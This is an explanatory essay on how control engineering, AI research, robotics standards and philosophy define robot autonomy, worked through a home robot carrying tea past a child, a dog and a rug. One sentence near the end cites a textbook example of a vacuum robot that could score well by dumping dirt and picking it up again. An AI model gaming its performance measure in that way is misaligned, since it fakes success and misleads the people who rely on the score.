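# Robot autonomy: what the term means in control, AI and robotics, and what it implies for safe service robots

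## Service robots and the terms needed to discuss their safety

A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, hospital delivery carts and machines that carry plates to restaurant tables. Engineers, AI researchers, roboticists and philosophers all describe some robots as autonomous. The word comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and each profession has developed its own meaning for it.

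Suppose an older person in an armchair asks a home robot with a wheeled base and one arm for tea. The robot lifts the cup in the kitchen, carries it across the living room, steering around a child playing on the floor, a roaming dog and the curled corner of a loose rug, and hands it over. People from different fields could agree on every fact about this trip and still disagree about whether the robot is autonomous. A roboticist who sees that nobody is holding a remote control may well call it autonomous. An AI researcher might hesitate on learning that programmers wrote all its responses in advance and that it has learned nothing since delivery. A control engineer would want to know whether it would still have arrived if the dog had lain down in its path. A philosopher could refuse to call it autonomous because it did not choose to bring tea.

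The disagreement matters in practice because a family that reads "autonomous" on the box may assume the robot will stop for a child, and none of these uses of the word implies that it will.

### What counts as a service robot

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard known as ISO 8373, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means, in short, working without human intervention. A service robot is a robot in personal or professional use that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. ISO lists serving items among the personal tasks, so the tea carrier qualifies. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable manipulator (an arm or similar mechanism) with at least three programmable axes, used for automation in an industrial environment.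 Medical robots form a separate category, so a hospital's surgical robot is not a service robot, although a cart that carries its linen is.

The 2012 edition of the standard also excluded industrial automation from its definition of service robots. ISO dropped that exclusion in 2021, so the definition, read literally, now allows a service robot to work on a factory floor. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, writes in its yearly market report *World Robotics* (2025) that the newer wording leaves room for interpretation because ISO does not clearly define an industrial environment. The federation therefore still sorts service robots by application. Its rules produce some odd cases, such as a wheeled transporter in a car plant that counts as a service robot. If someone bolts an arm to it, the federation counts the arm in its industrial statistics and keeps the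 platform in the service ones. The older exclusion is worth keeping for questions of safety, because the tea carrier differs from a robot in a car plant mostly in where it works.

The federation also separates consumer robots, which a layperson can set up and operate safely without training, from professional robots, which need a trained operator. The tea carrier is a consumer robot, in the group for care at home, and the people around it have had no safety training.

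Remotely controlled machines do not fit these definitions well. Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the same standard, includes bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery among its examples. In the home, an operator in an office could watch the living room through the robot's cameras and move a handle whose motion the arm copies, and the person in the room might never notice that someone else was controlling it. Strictly speaking, a manipulator that works only in this way is a "robotic device" rather than a robot, because it lacks autonomy. The International Federation of Robotics notes in a footnote that the words "autonomous" and "robot" are redundant together.

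The term has been used more loosely than that. Allen and Christensen (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, counted even fully teleoperated systems as service robots, and the federation itself includes robotic devices in its care-at-home group because limited autonomy may be necessary or desirable there. A person and a program can also share control. In the semi-autonomous mode of ISO's draft, both direct the motion at the same time and either can override the other. For example, the operator might override the robot's choice of route, while the program might override the operator to avoid hitting the child.

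Most service robots that people buy are simpler than the tea carrier. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before. These were mainly household machines for the mass market. Sales of professional service robots rose by 24% to almost 250,000. Transport and logistics accounted for nearly half of those (117,500), followed by hospitality and then cleaning.

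Suppliers also sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) for commercial and professional use. The federation says most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation. TechCentral.ie reported in *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) that many of the 7,000 do no productive work yet, and that research institutes and companies bought some of them to collect data for improving AI models. All the federation's service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not projected to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher. The federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

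### Structured and unstructured environments

Industrial robots still make up the larger professional market. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and had 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Many of these machines can repeat demanding work with great precision partly because engineers arrange the workplace around them.

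Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) use the welding robot to explain this in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course. The robot corrects its movements from sensor readings, because welding demands more precision than a fixed script can give. But the designers have shaped the surrounding factory together with the robot, foreseen most of the variations it will meet and prepared the responses. Every part on the production line is supposed to arrive at a set place and time. On the rare occasions when something else happens, a human supervisor steps in and restores normal operation. This is automation in the usual sense, which means doing a task with little or no human involvement, with the variations foreseen at design time.

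The living room is an unstructured environment, a place that is not arranged for the robot and whose contents and events nobody can list in advance. A rug that lay flat yesterday may be rumpled today, and a child may drop a toy in the doorway or treat the robot as a toy. A family can use the factory's method up to a point, by taping down the rug and shutting the dog in another room while the robot brings the tea. Each measure removes one possible surprise, but people will rearrange a home only so far, and there are also limits to what can be controlled in a hospital ward with visitors and confused patients.

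The standard vocabulary still reflects places where the important conditions are easy to measure. ISO's draft defines "normal operating conditions" as the range of conditions within which the maker expects the robot to perform as specified, and gives temperature, humidity, unstable electrical supply and electromagnetic fields as examples. A maker can measure each of these, but nobody has a comparable measure for what a child will do next. In 2015, Allen and Christensen were already asking for household machines that could handle unexpected events and recover from them, recognise their own failures, and remain safe.

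### How the robot gets the cup across the room

Gammelli and colleagues describe the working of such a robot as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting.

In the "see" stage, sensors collect raw data such as camera images, distances from a laser scanner and readings from the wheel motors. Software turns these into descriptions of nearby things, such as a dog two metres ahead or a flat surface with a raised edge. The "think" stage begins by merging these observations over time into one estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it, so that a child hidden behind a sofa for a second stays in the estimate. The software uses that estimate to select the next step, such as passing to the left of the dog and keeping off the rug. In the "act" stage, a planner converts the choice into a path, with speeds that the wheels and arm can physically follow, and controllers drive the motors to follow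 it. The robot's new position changes what the cameras pick up, and the cycle starts again.

A single cycle is a simplification. In practice the parts run in parallel at different rates, each using the latest output of the others, and Gammelli and colleagues prefer to picture a graph in which data flow between components. They give typical rates for a quadrotor drone. A home robot's rates would be different, but the drone's show why differences in rate matter. The last column below gives the distance a dog trotting at 2 metres per second would cover between updates.

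| Part of the system | Rate on the drone | Time between updates | Distance the dog covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D map of the surroundings | about 2 per second | 500 ms | 1 m |
| Path planner | about 10 per second | 100 ms | 20 cm |
| Object detection from camera images | about 30 per second | 33 ms | 7 cm |
| Motion controller | about 200 per second | 5 ms | 1 cm |
| Motion sensors | up to 1,000 per second | 1 ms | 2 mm |

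A map that is half a second old is accurate enough for the walls and the armchair, but the dog could have moved a metre in that time, so the planner also has to use the faster detections.

The whole arrangement depends on feedback, which means measuring the result of an action and using the measurement to correct the next one. Suppose one wheel rides up on the edge of the rug and the cup tips by three degrees. A sensor in the wrist registers the tilt, the controller turns the wrist back, and a few milliseconds later a new reading shows how much tilt remains. The controller needs no information about the rug and would respond the same way to a sloping floor. Feedback also corrects the route. If the dog lies down across the planned path, the next observations no longer fit the plan, and the planner computes a new one. But feedback can correct only errors that a sensor measures, and only after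 they have begun, so a very full cup may already spill at three degrees.

Engineers have traditionally built these stages as separate modules. A vision-language-action model replaces much of the chain with one learned model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words ("bring the tea to the armchair") into robot movements. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the robot still needs all three capabilities, even where the boundaries between them blur, and that combining learned parts with hand-built ones is often a good choice. Blurred boundaries also make accidents harder to investigate. In a modular robot, an investigator can look up where the software estimated the child to be at the moment of contact, but a single learned model may have no separate value for the child's position.

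### Harm, hazard, risk and intended use

Safety engineers use several everyday words in narrower senses. *Harm* is injury or damage to health, and many standards also include damage to property. On the tea trip, harm might be a scald to a child, or a broken hip if the robot knocks the older person over.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. The hot tea is a hazard even if nobody spills it, and so is the robot's moving weight.

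*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a designer can reduce either. For a robot that carries tea, the designer could add a lid to make spills less likely or lower the tea's temperature to make them less serious. The same probability can mean few spills for a household but many for the robot's maker. Suppose the robot spills on one trip in 10,000 and makes five trips a day. A single household would wait about five and a half years, on average, for its first spill, and might reasonably consider the robot safe. A maker with 100,000 such robots in use would have about 50 spills a day.

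A *safety function* is a function of a machine whose failure would raise the risk of harm. The standard example is the protective stop, which in ISO's draft halts the motion for safety reasons but keeps the program's place, so that the robot can carry on once the child has moved away. Reduced speed is another, and the draft limits it to 250 millimetres per second for manipulators. Speech is not a safety function in this task, because a failed loudspeaker would only annoy the family. Keeping the cup level is one whenever the drink is hot, because a spill could scald someone. Stopping can also cause harm. A welding arm can usually halt at once without hurting anybody, but a wheeled robot that brakes hard may spill the tea on the child in front of it.

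ISO treats such safeguards as a second resort, for hazards that designers cannot reasonably eliminate and risks that they cannot reduce enough through the design itself. A maker should therefore consider the lid and a lighter robot before relying on the stop.

*Intended use* is the use for which the maker designs the robot and assesses its risks. In ISO's vocabulary, validation confirms with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use, so the intended use determines what a successful test means. The maker of the tea carrier might specify lidded cups, level floors and a household of adults. Tests could validate the robot for that use without any trials near a curled rug or a small child, even though the family's home has both.

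## Control engineering: autonomy as reaching goals under uncertainty

A control engineer has to make a machine do its job without knowing exactly what conditions it will face. Panos Antsaklis, a control engineer at the University of Notre Dame, has based a definition of autonomy on this problem in a series of papers starting in the late 1980s.

*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines autonomy for a system S relative to a set of goals G and a set of uncertainties U. The uncertainties are variations inside the machine or around it that affect the goals. S is autonomous with respect to G under U if it can achieve every goal in G without outside intervention, despite all the uncertainties in U.

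For the tea carrier, G might be to deliver the cup, spill nothing and touch nobody. U might include a rug edge up to 3 centimetres high and a dog moving at up to 2 metres per second. A robot that achieves all of G under those conditions is autonomous with respect to that G and U. If the family then expands U to include a child who pulls on the arm, the robot may no longer be autonomous, even though it has not changed.

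The robot has to be able to repeat the performance over long periods, so one good demonstration is not enough. A goal may include a probability, such as "spill on no more than one trip in 10,000", which is more realistic than "never spill".

"Autonomous" on its own is therefore as incomplete as "optimal". To check whether a route is optimal, we need to know whether it is meant to be the shortest or the cheapest, and which roads are closed. Antsaklis points out that anything can be optimal with respect to something. Just as constraints can be too tight for any route to satisfy, uncertainties can be too large for any controller to reach the goals. If U contains a dog that may leap at the arm at any moment, probably no robot is autonomous with respect to carrying an open cup without spilling.

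Without uncertainty, a system could reach its goals by following a fixed list of commands. Engineers call this open-loop control because no measurements are fed back to correct the commands. In *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited*, Antsaklis (2011) counts an ordinary feedback loop as autonomous with respect to stability, under a certain level of disturbance. An open loop lacks this autonomy because nothing in it compensates when conditions change.

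### From the definition to a level

The definition gives two ways to compare machines. If two robots achieve the same goals and one of them does so under a larger set of uncertainties, that robot is more autonomous. If both face the same uncertainties and one achieves more goals, that one is more autonomous. Antsaklis combines the two comparisons in a formula for the level of autonomy L:

L = M(G) × M(U)

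M(G) measures the goals and should reflect their number, importance and complexity. M(U) measures the uncertainties under which the machine achieves those goals and should reflect their number, size and frequency. The two comparisons would hold whether these measures were added or multiplied. But a boulder in the living room has no goals, so a product gives it a score of zero, while a sum would give it a high score for withstanding the dog, the child and the rug.

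Antsaklis also reads the formula as L = P × R, where performance P measures the goals and robustness R measures the uncertainties. At a fixed level of autonomy, more of one means less of the other. For example, a robot that has to bring the tea in half the time may no longer be able to handle the curled rug. This trade-off follows from holding L fixed, so it does not show that a designer must always sacrifice one for the other, and a better sensor in the wrist might improve both.

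M(I) measures the outside intervention a machine needs to reach its goals. Antsaklis assumes that it is the inverse of the uncertainty measure, so M(I) × M(U) = 1. Replacing M(U) with 1/M(I) gives L = M(G)/M(I). A simple home thermostat, for example, needs somebody to change the setting when people go out or go to bed. A smart one with occupancy sensors achieves the same comfort with less help, so its level of autonomy is higher.

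The values of L depend heavily on the scale, as Antsaklis's example using the car industry's levels of driving automation (0 to 5) shows. With M(G) fixed at 10 and M(U) rising from 0.1 to 10, level 4 gets L = 80 and level 5 gets 100. Antsaklis then tries a different scale, on which the need for intervention falls from 10 to 0.1, mostly in even steps. Level 5 still gets 100, but level 4 now gets 5. The levels stay in the same order, but moving from level 4 to level 5 now multiplies L by 20 instead of raising it by 25%.

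A system's level of autonomy also depends on who counts as outside it. A car and its driver together are highly autonomous, but the car alone is less so. The same goes for a home robot and its remote operator. A seller could truthfully describe the pair as highly autonomous, so a buyer should ask whether the seller is counting the operator as part of the system.

### Entropy

Antsaklis suggests entropy, H, as a measure of the uncertainties, so that L = M(G) × H. In information theory, entropy measures unpredictability in bits. If the dog is equally likely to be in any of eight places, the entropy is three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. By this measure, a robot that can deliver the tea with the dog in any of eight places is more autonomous than one that can deliver it only with the dog in one of two places.

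Antsaklis also writes that lower entropy allows more goals, and so a higher level of autonomy. Lower entropy reduces L if the goals stay the same, but here they change too. If the family confines the dog to two places, the robot may be able to take on more jobs. By the formula, however, a fall from three bits to one raises L only if the measure of the goals more than triples, so making a home more predictable can make a robot more useful without making it more autonomous.

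*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that the most entropy a feedback controller can remove from a system is the most an open-loop controller could remove, plus the information the feedback controller has obtained about the system. Suppose a bump leaves the cup at one of eight equally likely tilts: 1, 3, 5 or 7 degrees to the left or right. The entropy is then three bits. Turning the wrist by a fixed amount shifts all eight possibilities and removes none. Adding a sensor that can only tell left from right supplies one bit. If the wrist then turns 4 degrees against the tilt, four possibilities remain (1 or 3 degrees to either side), which is two bits, the least that any program could achieve with that sensor.

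### Cruise control, adaptive control and the airport train

Antsaklis's standard example is cruise control, whose goal is to hold a car near a set speed. The uncertainties include the slope, the road surface, the wind, the car's age and whether its engine is cold. The controller can handle a limited range of these conditions by itself, which Antsaklis calls its operating region. A very steep hill is outside this region, so the driver has to step in. A camera that detected the hill early enough for the car to change gear would enlarge the region. A system that also keeps its distance from the car ahead has an additional goal.

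The controller in basic cruise control has fixed settings, and Antsaklis gives such controllers a low degree of autonomy. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, so it can handle larger changes in the machine. The wrist of the tea carrier might have settings that suit a full mug, for instance, and adjust them when the mug is half empty. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early method from 1958, the MIT rule:

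dθ/dt = −k e ∂e/∂θ

θ is the setting, e is the error (the difference between what the machine does and what it should do), and k sets the speed of adjustment. The rule keeps moving the setting in the direction that reduces the error.

Engineers soon found that the rule could make a machine unstable, especially if the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Later methods were proved stable, but mainly for cases where the unknowns were fixed properties of the machine, such as its weight. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, it was clear by the early 1980s that these methods were also inadequate for handling outside disturbances and behaviour missing from the engineers' model. So an adaptive controller is more autonomous than a fixed one if U consists of unknown weights, but perhaps not if U also includes gusts of wind.

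The loss of an X-15 research aircraft on 15 November 1967 shows how serious the gap can be. According to the NASA report *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, it was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system. It went into uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour with a detailed model of that controller. One accident cannot settle whether adaptive control is safer than fixed control, but it is a reason to ask which conditions any extra adaptability covers.

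Antsaklis contrasts a driverless airport train with a car in a city. Rails and barriers make it reasonably certain that nobody will cross the train's track, so the main remaining uncertainty is the flow of passengers at each station. A car has to deal with pedestrians, traffic lights, bad weather and other drivers who change lanes without warning. The train's designers have made the uncertainty U small, as a family does for a home robot by taping down the rug.

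The train also exposes a weakness in the intervention formula. It rarely needs help because its surroundings are simple, so M(I) and M(U) are both small and can no longer multiply to 1. The small M(I) still makes M(G)/M(I) large. Counting interventions is a fair substitute for measuring uncertainty only when the machines work in similar surroundings. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, make a related criticism of California's disengagement rate for self-driving cars, which a company can improve by choosing easy routes, hours and weather.

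### The autonomous spacecraft

The definition came from a summer Antsaklis spent at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working out what a spacecraft would need to act without mission control. Antsaklis and colleagues proposed a three-layer controller. The table shows what each layer does in their example, a satellite repair, and in an invented equivalent for the tea.

| Layer | Work | Satellite repair | Tea trip |
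|---|---|---|---|
| Management and organisation | Takes the request, checks that it is feasible, plans the subtasks | Go to the satellite, open the hatch, repair | Lift the cup, carry it, hand it over |
| Coordination | Splits each subtask into steps and selects stored control methods | Go to a first point, manoeuvre around an obstacle, arrive and wait | Pass left of the sofa, go around the dog, stop at the armchair |
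| Execution | Runs the control methods through sensors and motors | Move forward 10 metres, then turn right | Set wheel speeds, keep the wrist level |

Commands travel down the layers, and reports on results and the condition of the parts travel up. The top layer plans further ahead, works more slowly and uses less precise descriptions. It relies on the kind of decision-making people associate with AI, while the bottom layer uses conventional control algorithms.

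Much of the design deals with failures, because U includes faults in the machine itself. The controller has to detect a fault, work out which part has failed and, if necessary, switch to a different way of controlling the machine. If the tea carrier's wrist motor lost half its strength, for example, the robot might refuse full mugs and drive more slowly. Lower layers normally need clearance from higher ones for some of their actions, but for safety Antsaklis lets them respond to failures on their own to some extent. Human operators can override everything. In 2020 Antsaklis remarked that work on autonomous cars was not addressing this kind of fault detection and reconfiguration.

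### Control and intelligence

Antsaklis claims that every autonomous system is a control system, because an autonomous system has goals and some mechanism for reaching them under uncertainty, and anything with these is a control system. The claim is close to true by definition, since "control" is used very broadly here. In a steel mill, it covers the speed of the rollers, the alarms and the choice of which order to process next. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, share the general view but use "control" more narrowly. For them, autonomy is determining what needs doing, and control is doing it. On the tea trip, choosing to go around the dog would be autonomy and turning the wheels would be control, whereas Antsaklis would call both control.

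Antsaklis also separates autonomy from intelligence, writing that "autonomy is the goal and intelligent means is one way to achieve it". The definition mentions only goals and uncertainties, so a machine can meet it by learning, planning or following a table of rules. Antsaklis does expect higher autonomy to involve more intelligence in most cases, but what people call intelligent changes over time. Route planning began as an AI problem, and ordinary algorithms took over parts of it as engineers came to understand it better. A planner does not become less autonomous when people stop calling its method AI. The family with the tea carrier can therefore learn little from "AI-powered" on the box about which rugs and dogs the robot can handle.

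### Ranking two tea carriers

A hypothetical Robot A has two goals, to deliver the tea and to touch nobody. It achieves them despite six uncertainties: a curled rug, a roaming dog, a child on the floor, a wet patch, poor light and moved furniture. A hypothetical Robot B has the same two goals and must also collect the empty cup, fetch the newspaper and open the curtains. It achieves all five goals despite poor light and moved furniture, but not under the other four uncertainties.

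A has the higher level by count. But frequency is also supposed to matter, so suppose that in this household 95% of trips involve nothing beyond A's list and 60% involve nothing beyond B's. By those shares, B ranks higher. If the family then weights the goals by importance, with 10 points for touching nobody, 3 for delivering the tea and 1 for each extra job, A ranks higher again.

| Measure of goals | Measure of uncertainties | Robot A | Robot B |
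|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Number | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Number | Share of trips covered | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 | 5 × 0.60 = 3.0 |
| Importance | Share of trips covered | 13 × 0.95 = 12.35 | 16 × 0.60 = 9.6 |

Every row compares the same robots. The middle row gives reason to doubt L as a guide to safety. B scores higher there because it fetches newspapers and opens curtains, even though on 40% of trips nobody can guarantee that it will not touch the child. Because L is a product, enough extra goals can always make up for missing robustness.

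### Three objections

If autonomy means reaching goals under uncertainty, a thermostat is autonomous, because it holds a temperature without help while the weather changes. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, disagrees. In *Autonomous Systems* (2018), he calls the thermostat automated but not autonomous, because it follows an explicit rule for a fixed set of goals and its readings need no interpretation. He holds that an autonomous agent uses at least one of five functions: interpreting what it senses, modelling its surroundings, managing goals, planning, and adapting itself. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) also separates automation from autonomy, and treats the ability to make one's own decisions in a complex environment as the central feature of autonomy.

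Antsaklis can reply that the thermostat is autonomous to a very low degree, and that any scale needs something near the bottom. This approach is also more useful for protecting the child on the floor, because a simple rule that stops the robot every time is better than a sophisticated planner that sometimes fails. But if even a thermostat counts as autonomous, a buyer learns almost nothing from the word "autonomous" alone, and the difference between automation and autonomy becomes a matter of degree.

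**The sets have no natural measure**, as the tea carriers show. Antsaklis concedes that measuring the degree of autonomy is "non-trivial", particularly when the goals differ. The definition still allows some rankings without numbers. A Robot C that achieved everything A does, under every condition A can handle, and could also manage stairs would rank above A on any reasonable measure. Sifakis likewise uses only a partial order, in which some pairs of machines have no ranking, and applies it only to agents with identical goals.

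Another reply is to measure each required ability against a minimum. Gyagenda and Roth divide the error variance a task allows by the machine's actual error variance, and assign a score of zero if the machine's variance exceeds the limit. If the task allows the cup's tilt a standard deviation of up to 2 degrees, a robot with 1 degree scores 4 (the variances are 4 and 1), and a robot with 3 degrees scores zero for that ability. Someone still has to choose the limit, but the method makes that choice explicit.

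**Nobody can list U for a home.** This is the most serious objection for service robots. The definition requires the robot to succeed in the presence of everything in U, and the items can occur together. Robot A's six uncertainties make 64 combinations even if each is treated only as present or absent. A real home adds events that no designer thought of.

An engineer can define U as a set of ranges rather than a list of events. For example, U could include any obstacle taller than 5 centimetres that approaches at up to 2 metres per second, which covers dogs, children and toy trucks without naming them. Makers of automated vehicles already do something similar when they specify an operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines this as the part of a vehicle's possible surroundings within which engineers have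 designed it to operate safely. Makers specify the domain through statements about attributes of the surroundings, although statements in everyday language can be ambiguous. Ranges help only with the attributes that somebody thought to include. A child who climbs onto the robot's base may be within every limit on size and speed and still be in danger, and finding such hazards in advance remains an open problem.

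### Staying inside the operating region

Antsaklis (1998), in *Setting the Stage*, described the degree of autonomy as the size of the region within which a system acts "on its own in a safe manner towards the goal". The formal definition does not mention safety. By that definition, a robot that delivers every cup but knocks the child over on the way is fully autonomous if the goal set G contains only the delivery. Safety therefore has to be among the goals, and safe autonomous behaviour then means staying inside the operating region where the maker can guarantee all the goals, including the safety goals.

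Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes transient goals, which end once the agent reaches them, from invariant goals, which it must respect the whole time. Delivering the tea is a transient goal, while the safety goal of touching nobody is invariant. The regions for these goals can differ in size. If the child runs out from behind the sofa, the robot can give up on the delivery, but it still has to avoid the child. A sensible maker would therefore make the region for the safety goals larger than the region for the tea, and have the robot stop or call for help before it leaves the safety region. To do that, the robot needs a way to detect that it is near the edge, which is part of what safety filters are for.

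The family cannot easily see the limits of the robot's autonomy. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) notes that designers can specify a level of autonomy but observers cannot measure it in the field, where the system's behaviour may fall short of that level or exceed it. The family therefore depends on the maker's guarantee, which can be strong or weak. Sifakis says safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around one in 100 million hours of operation. For a maker with 100,000 tea carriers that each work an hour a day, that would mean roughly one dangerous failure every three years across all the homes. Sifakis thinks AI components cannot currently achieve this rate, so a maker who wants to promise it would have to meet the safety goals with something simpler, such as a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels.

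## Artificial intelligence and philosophy: autonomy as learning and self-government

By Antsaklis's definition, a tea carrier that can cross a curled rug is equally autonomous whether it learned to do so in the family's living room or was programmed to at the factory. Many AI researchers consider this difference between learning and being programmed the main one. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts, which are what its sensors take in at a given moment. An agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through motors or other actuators.

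### Learning to correct the designer

Russell and Norvig use two insects to show what goes wrong without this kind of autonomy. One is the dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If somebody removes the ball on the way back, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. Evolution has built into its behaviour the assumption that the ball will be there.

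The female sphex wasp does slightly better. It digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar, drags it to the entrance, goes inside to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar in as food for its young. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of moves. The wasp notices that the caterpillar has moved and responds sensibly by dragging it back, but it cannot learn that the plan keeps failing.

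A tea carrier could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it is programmed to put the cup on a side table, check that the armchair is clear, and come back for the cup. During the check, the child moves the cup to the floor. The robot puts it back and checks again, and this could repeat for as long as the child keeps moving the cup.

Russell and Norvig tie autonomy to rationality. They define a rational agent as one that picks the action with the best expected score on some performance measure, given its percepts so far and its built-in knowledge. That knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, so the agent should learn what it can to compensate. A robot vacuum that learns where and when dirt appears will do better than one that does not. A rational agent can also need to take actions that only gather information, such as slowing down to look behind the sofa before driving past it.

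They do not ask for complete autonomy from the first day. An agent with neither knowledge nor experience could only act at random, which nobody wants from a robot holding hot tea. The designer's knowledge gets the robot started, and experience can gradually replace it. An invented calculation shows how. Two makers each build in a guess about how often the dog will be lying in the doorway, and give that guess the same weight as ten observed trips. After n trips, on k of which the dog was there, the robot's estimate is:

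(10 × guess + k) / (10 + n)

In this household the dog is in the doorway on 60% of trips.

| Trips so far | Estimate if the maker guessed 10% | Estimate if the maker guessed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 75% |
| 100 | 55% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |

The makers' guesses still have a large effect after ten trips, but after a thousand, nobody could tell from the rounded estimates which maker had built which robot.

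A robot can have autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, which depends on how much it relies on its own learning rather than its designers' knowledge, without having autonomy under uncertainty, and vice versa. If its engineers had foreseen every rug, dog and child in the house, it could carry the tea perfectly and still have very little autonomy by Russell and Norvig's standard. A robot that learned everything from experience would have plenty of autonomy by that standard, even in the weeks when it still spilled the tea.

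The designer also sets the performance measure for a machine that is autonomous in the learning sense, so however much the machine learns, it learns only to score well on someone else's measure. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up, which could score very well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

### Agents with an agenda

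Goals play a larger part in the definitions of an autonomous agent that AI researchers proposed in the 1990s. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, a pioneer of this work, described autonomous agent research, or "bottom-up" AI, as a new wave that had emerged since 1985, in contrast to the mainstream approach based on stored knowledge (Maes, 1994). A year later, Maes defined autonomous agents as computational systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment to achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. Because the definition itself uses "autonomously", it explains little about autonomy, but it makes clear that the goals come from the designer.

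Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared this definition with several others and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program is not an agent under their definition because its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment. For example, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room.

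Franklin and Graesser count an agenda as the agent's own even if a designer put it there, much as evolution gave animals their drives, so "its own agenda" implies less self-government than it may seem to. They accept that a thermostat therefore qualifies as an autonomous agent. They treat learning as optional, along with mobility and a believable personality. A tea carrier that has learned nothing since delivery is therefore an autonomous agent by their definition, although Russell and Norvig would say it lacks autonomy.

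The roboticists Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022) apply the broad definition to robots in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, while noting that it also covers thermostats. They also quote a narrower definition from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. Under this definition, an autonomous system can by itself work out several ways to reach a goal and choose one, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. This seems to exclude the thermostat, which has one fixed response to each temperature. It would include a tea-carrying robot that works out three routes to the armchair and picks one, even though somebody else chose the destination.

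### Choosing the means and choosing the goal

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treats choosing a route and choosing a destination as two different kinds of autonomy. In a comment in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), he starts from the point that autonomy is a relation, meaning that a system is autonomous from someone or something with respect to some matter. The tea carrier might be autonomous from the older person in choosing its route, but not in choosing the drink.

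In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) calls freedom to choose the means "executive" autonomy. Goal (or motivational) autonomy requires the system to have goals of its own. A robot that only carries out orders lacks goal autonomy, even if it may choose when and how to carry them out.

On this account, evolution or a designer may build goals into a system. The system can also learn goals, or discover them by reasoning, as when the robot works out that it has to move a toy truck before it can reach the armchair. It can also adopt goals from someone else. In Castelfranchi's definition, X adopts Y's goal if X comes to have that goal because X believes that Y has it, and X keeps it only as long as it is Y's goal.

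Adoption would be useful in a home robot. Suppose the older person falls asleep while the kettle is boiling. A robot with a stored command to deliver tea will bring the hot drink anyway. A robot that had adopted the person's goal would give up the delivery once it concluded that the person no longer wanted tea. Castelfranchi writes that a self-motivated agent can adopt other people's goals out of altruism, for its own advantage or for the sake of a shared goal, so goal autonomy does not have to mean selfishness. The agent does need some motive for adopting them, whereas a program that tracks the user's wishes and acts on them can produce the same behaviour without one.

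Some research on curiosity comes closer to goal autonomy. Roboticists give a learning robot a general goal, such as seeking novelty or improving its skills, and let it set its own specific tasks. The robot might, for example, learn to open a drawer without being asked. But programmers still wrote the measure of novelty that led it to choose that task.

### Steering oneself and making one's own laws

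The word's Greek roots imply a stricter standard. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, notes that in ordinary language an autonomous person, region or state is self-governing and subject to its own laws. The opposite is heteronomous, or externally controlled. The controller in the tea carrier's wrist steers itself by correcting each tilt without help, but an engineer decided that the cup should be level. A self-governing system would also make that kind of decision. According to *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, fields such as biology, philosophy, ethics and law share this idea of making one's own laws, whereas robotics uses the word so loosely that other existing terms would be more suitable.

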